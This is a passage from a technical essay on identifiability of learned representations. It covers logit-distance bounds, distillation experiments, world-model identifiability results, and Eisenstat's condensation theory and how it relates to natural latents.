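d² ≤ (4 (ln τ)²/τ) × KL divergence in nats

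With k labels, τ cannot exceed 1/k, so the bound still depends indirectly on the number of labels. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the factor is at least 53 million. Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on τ is the best possible up to logarithmic factors, even if we replace KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Jensen–Shannon fixed the resampling argument for natural latents, but it cannot help here because it too gives little weight to labels that have low probability under both models.

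The logit distance d also limits the error in carrying a concept from one model to the other. Suppose a linear function of one model's embeddings gives the probabilities of a concept's values, such as the colour of a bird's crest. Then some linear function of the other model's embeddings matches those probabilities to within a KL divergence of ½a²d², where a measures the size of the concept's weights when written in terms of the unembeddings. The bound has no separate factor for the dimension or the number of labels, although both can affect a and d.

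Nielsen and colleagues trained "student" networks to imitate a "teacher". Some students minimised KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities, and others minimised the squared logit distance.

| Data | Student minimised | Accuracy on labels | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 7 labels | KL divergence | 0.999 | 0.58 |
| Synthetic, 7 labels | Squared logit distance | 0.999 | 0.999 |
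| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes | KL divergence | 0.480 | 0.515 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes | Squared logit distance | 0.493 | 0.763 |

On a third dataset, of synthetic bird pictures, linear classifiers predicted 33 attributes from the teacher's embeddings with high accuracy. They did only slightly better than chance on the embeddings of students that minimised KL. For students that minimised the absolute difference in logits, the classifiers' accuracy came within 17 percentage points of their accuracy on the teacher's embeddings.

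This difference is striking, but KL divergence may not account for all of it. On the synthetic and bird data, the students that matched logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so some of the gap could come from how well each method trains.

These theorems cover only the last layer. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends approximate identifiability to earlier layers, which affect the output nonlinearly, and recovers them up to rigid transformations such as rotations.

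Other recent results concern *world models*, which predict how an environment will change. Their constants tend to depend on how well conditioned the problem is:

- *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) bounds the nonlinear distortion in a learned representation by a multiple of the encoder's excess loss divided by a spectral gap γ. As γ shrinks, distorted features predict the future almost as well as the true ones.
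- *InfluenceField* (2026) assumes that K separate losses and one overall loss are all at most ε. Its error bound grows in proportion to √K, √ε and κ³, where κ is the condition number of a matrix that relates the learned coordinates to the true ones. At κ = 10, that last factor is 1,000. None of the trained models reached a loss low enough for the theorem to apply.
- *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) bounds the error in recovering the true coordinates by using two quantities. One is the distance of the representation's covariance matrix from the identity, which sums over every pair of coordinates. If each entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix is off by 0.001, this distance is 4.1. The other is the amount by which the training loss exceeds its minimum for that covariance. This excess can be tiny when the paired states used in training are very similar. With one normally distributed coordinate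 and a correlation of 0.99 between paired states, a representation that records only the square of the coordinate, rescaled to variance 1, is just 0.02 above the minimum. A valid bound therefore has to magnify the excess more and more as the correlation approaches 1. The bound held in all the experiments that tested it.

A weak direction in these theorems plays much the same role as a rare outcome in reverse Pinsker inequalities. Both allow a small change in a model's predictions to accompany a large change in something else.

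More observables can also help. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, studied models of p yes-or-no observations, such as a student's answers to p exam questions. Each answer depends on the student's hidden abilities and the question's difficulty. Without assumptions about how abilities vary between students, the exam results almost never determine the difficulties exactly. Answers to p questions have only 2ᵖ possible patterns, so a change in the distribution of a continuous ability can offset a small change in difficulty and leave the probability of every pattern the same.

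But the possible change is tiny when the exam is long. Cui and Xu proved that two models with identical predictions have parameters that differ by at most

C exp(−c(ln p)²)

up to a rotation of the abilities, where C and c are positive constants for a fixed number of abilities. This shrinks faster than any power of 1/p. The ambiguity in the distribution of abilities shrinks only like 1/√p. The result assumes that the models agree exactly on the observables, so it complements the work on near agreement instead of replacing it.

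### Condensation

Identifiability theorems compare whole representations, and a natural latent is a single variable. People's models of the world seem to contain many concepts that apply to different things. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of *condensation* is about when two such collections of concepts must correspond.

In condensation, each latent has a *scope*, the set of observables it helps describe. There can be one latent Λ_S, with scope S, for every non-empty set S of observables, though most are usually constant. The one strict rule is that the latents whose scopes include an observable must together determine it exactly.

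We then ask how many bits someone has to read to learn about a set B of observables. The reader looks up every latent whose scope overlaps B. The *simple score* adds up their entropies:

simple score(B) = Σ H(Λ_S), over all S that overlap B

The *conditioned score* doesn't charge for information that a latent shares with latents of wider scope:

conditioned score(B) = Σ H(Λ_S | all Λ_T with T strictly containing S), over all S that overlap B

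Neither score can be less than H(X_B), the entropy of the observables in B, because the latents the reader looks up determine those observables. A condensation is *perfect* if the conditioned score equals H(X_B) for every B.

The post *elementary condensation* gives an example with three words. A fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools, and each word is then picked from two in that topic, such as "cat" and "dog". Any two words have a joint entropy of 3 bits, one for the topic and one for each choice of word.

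| Where the topic is stored | Bits read for words 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| Separately inside each word | 4 |
| Once, with scope {1,2,3} | 3 |
| With scope {2,3}, and again inside word 1 | 4 |

Only the middle arrangement reads the topic exactly once, whichever words we ask about.

Another post, *a summary of condensation and its relation to natural*, shows why the score has to cover many sets. Its example has 36 points in four clusters, and the clusters form two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores perfectly on the whole dataset but very badly on most smaller sets, because answering a question about one late point requires reading many earlier ones. A model with latents for the centre of each cluster, the centre of each group and the shape that all clusters share scores much better on most sets.

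If two condensations are perfect, for every scope S, the latents with scope S or wider in one model determine those in the other. The individual latents need not match, because one model may store a fact at a slightly wider scope than the other.

### The approximate correspondence theorem

For imperfect condensations, Eisenstat has an approximate theorem, which *research directions in condensation* outlines. Let G be any group of Alice's latents, and choose some sets of observables B₁, …, B_k. Let D be the group of Bob's latents whose scopes overlap every one of these sets. For two sets, the bound is

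H(G|D) ≤ H(G|X_{B₁}) + H(G|X_{B₂}) + I(U₁;U₂|D)

where U₁ and U₂ are the groups of Bob's latents that overlap B₁ and B₂. This follows from Mediator Determines Redund, with U₁ and U₂ as the observables and D as the mediator. U₁ determines X_{B₁}, so it reveals at least as much about G, and likewise for U₂. Applying the same step again for each further set gives k terms like H(G|X_B) and k − 1 conditional mutual informations between Bob's latents.

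Every term in the bound has a coefficient of 1, and no term contains the alphabet size. The bound is therefore the same for bits as for whole passages, as long as the errors are the same. This is also true of the main theorem of natural latents.

The number of observables matters through k. Suppose that every conditioned score in both models is within ε of its minimum. Any single observable then determines all the latents that help to describe it to within ε, and each mutual information between Bob's latents is also at most ε. To compare the latents at scope S or wider, we can take each observable in S as one of the sets B. The total is at most

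(2|S| − 1)ε

where |S| is the number of observables in S. For two observables this is 3ε, the same as for natural latents whose three errors are all ε. For 1,000 observables it is 1,999ε.

A uniform ε is also a strong requirement. Suppose one latent for 1,000 flips of Carol's coin is the bias rounded to about the nearest tenth, with ten equally likely values. Answering a question about a single flip requires reading 3.3 bits about the bias, although the flip has only 1 bit of entropy. The score is about 3 bits too high, and 1,000 such errors would make the bound useless.

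Larger sets work much better here. If B₁ and B₂ are the first and last 500 flips, each set leaves only about 0.4 bits of uncertainty about the rounded bias. Bob's latents that overlap both halves therefore determine the rounded bias to within about 0.9 bits, plus the error in Bob's independence condition. Wentworth and Lorell recommend the same grouping for natural latents, but with natural latents we have to choose the grouping before defining the latent. In condensation, we can keep 1,000 separate observables and choose different groups for different concepts.

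The drawback is that D may become larger, because it now contains all of Bob's latents that overlap both halves, including any that concern only flips 500 and 501. The theorem guarantees that this larger collection determines Alice's concept, but not that any single one of Bob's latents corresponds to it.

*research directions in condensation* proposes a stronger condition, *almost perfect condensation*, to deal with this. It requires that there are at most m latents, that enough of the observables in a latent's scope determine it to within ε, and that the independence conditions between latents hold to within ε. At most m sets B are then enough to exclude the unwanted latents, and the total error is less than 2mε. The bound depends on the number of latents, not the number of observables, so extra measurements of the same few things do not weaken it unless they require extra latents.

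If the scopes of different latents are also far enough apart, the latents in two almost perfect condensations should match one to one. Eisenstat sketches these results but says there is not yet a good reference for the definition. The separation condition is also restrictive. In a picture of a tree, one latent might describe the whole tree and another a single branch. Someone who has seen everything except the branch should be able to reconstruct the first latent but not the second, which is hard to arrange if the branch makes up much of the tree. For patterns with structure at every scale, the best we can hope for may be that a few latents in one model determine each latent in the other.

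### Condensation and natural latents

Neither theory makes the other redundant, and we can convert between them. Given a natural latent over some observables, we can store the latent at the scope that includes all of them and each observable at its own scope. *a summary of condensation and its relation to natural* shows that if the natural latent's errors are at most ε, every conditioned score is within 2ε of its minimum.

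Lorell's 2026 theorem is also useful here. Condensation penalises a latent for every bit of private noise, so a stochastic natural latent can score very badly. Replacing it with the deterministic latent Γ fixes this. If two observables have a stochastic natural latent with total error ε, they have a condensation whose conditioned scores are all within 96ε of their minimum.

In the other direction, one good condensation contains many natural latents. For any group of observables, the latents that help describe more than one of them together form a natural latent in the weak sense, meaning that it can still be determined when any one observable is left out. If nearly all the group's shared information is in latents that cover the whole group, any single observable is enough to determine it.

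Condensation is therefore better at describing a world with many concepts. When Carol changes dice halfway through, a condensation can store each half's bias, which a natural latent between the halves would leave out. A condensation can also store a fact about the whole dataset alongside facts about its parts.

Natural latents are much easier to check than condensations. A natural latent over two observables has three errors to estimate, whereas a condensation has a score for every set of observables, which means 255 scores for eight words and about 10¹⁵ for fifty. The translation theorem for natural latents also has a converse.

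*elementary condensation* reports early experiments that apply the score to small language models, using windows of a few words. One set of candidate concepts came from a sparse autoencoder, which describes a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Another came from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activity varies most. On the openings of children's stories, the autoencoder's features scored better than the principal components, and both beat random directions.

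The order reversed on a task where GPT-2 had to recognise which of 50 words had been repeated. The autoencoder used its features on individual words, while each principal component split the list into two large groups. With only four yes-or-no features available, broad splits give more information about which word was repeated. So the score can distinguish between methods without always favouring the same one. But these experiments did not test whether two representations with good scores contain the same concepts, which is what the correspondence theorem is about.

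Condensation has the same weakness as natural latents when two models only nearly agree. Abram Demski's post *condensation and relevance* notes that both theories start from an assumed correspondence between a few given variables. In the blank-or-string example, Bob could store "a string appeared" with a scope of both observables, and store the string twice, once for each observable. This takes only 0.01 bits more than the minimum in his model, but 10 bits more in Alice's.

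Eisenstat is also developing a version of condensation based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. This version describes particular data instead of a probability distribution, which might avoid some of the difficulty because two agents can have exactly the same data but disagree about how likely it was.
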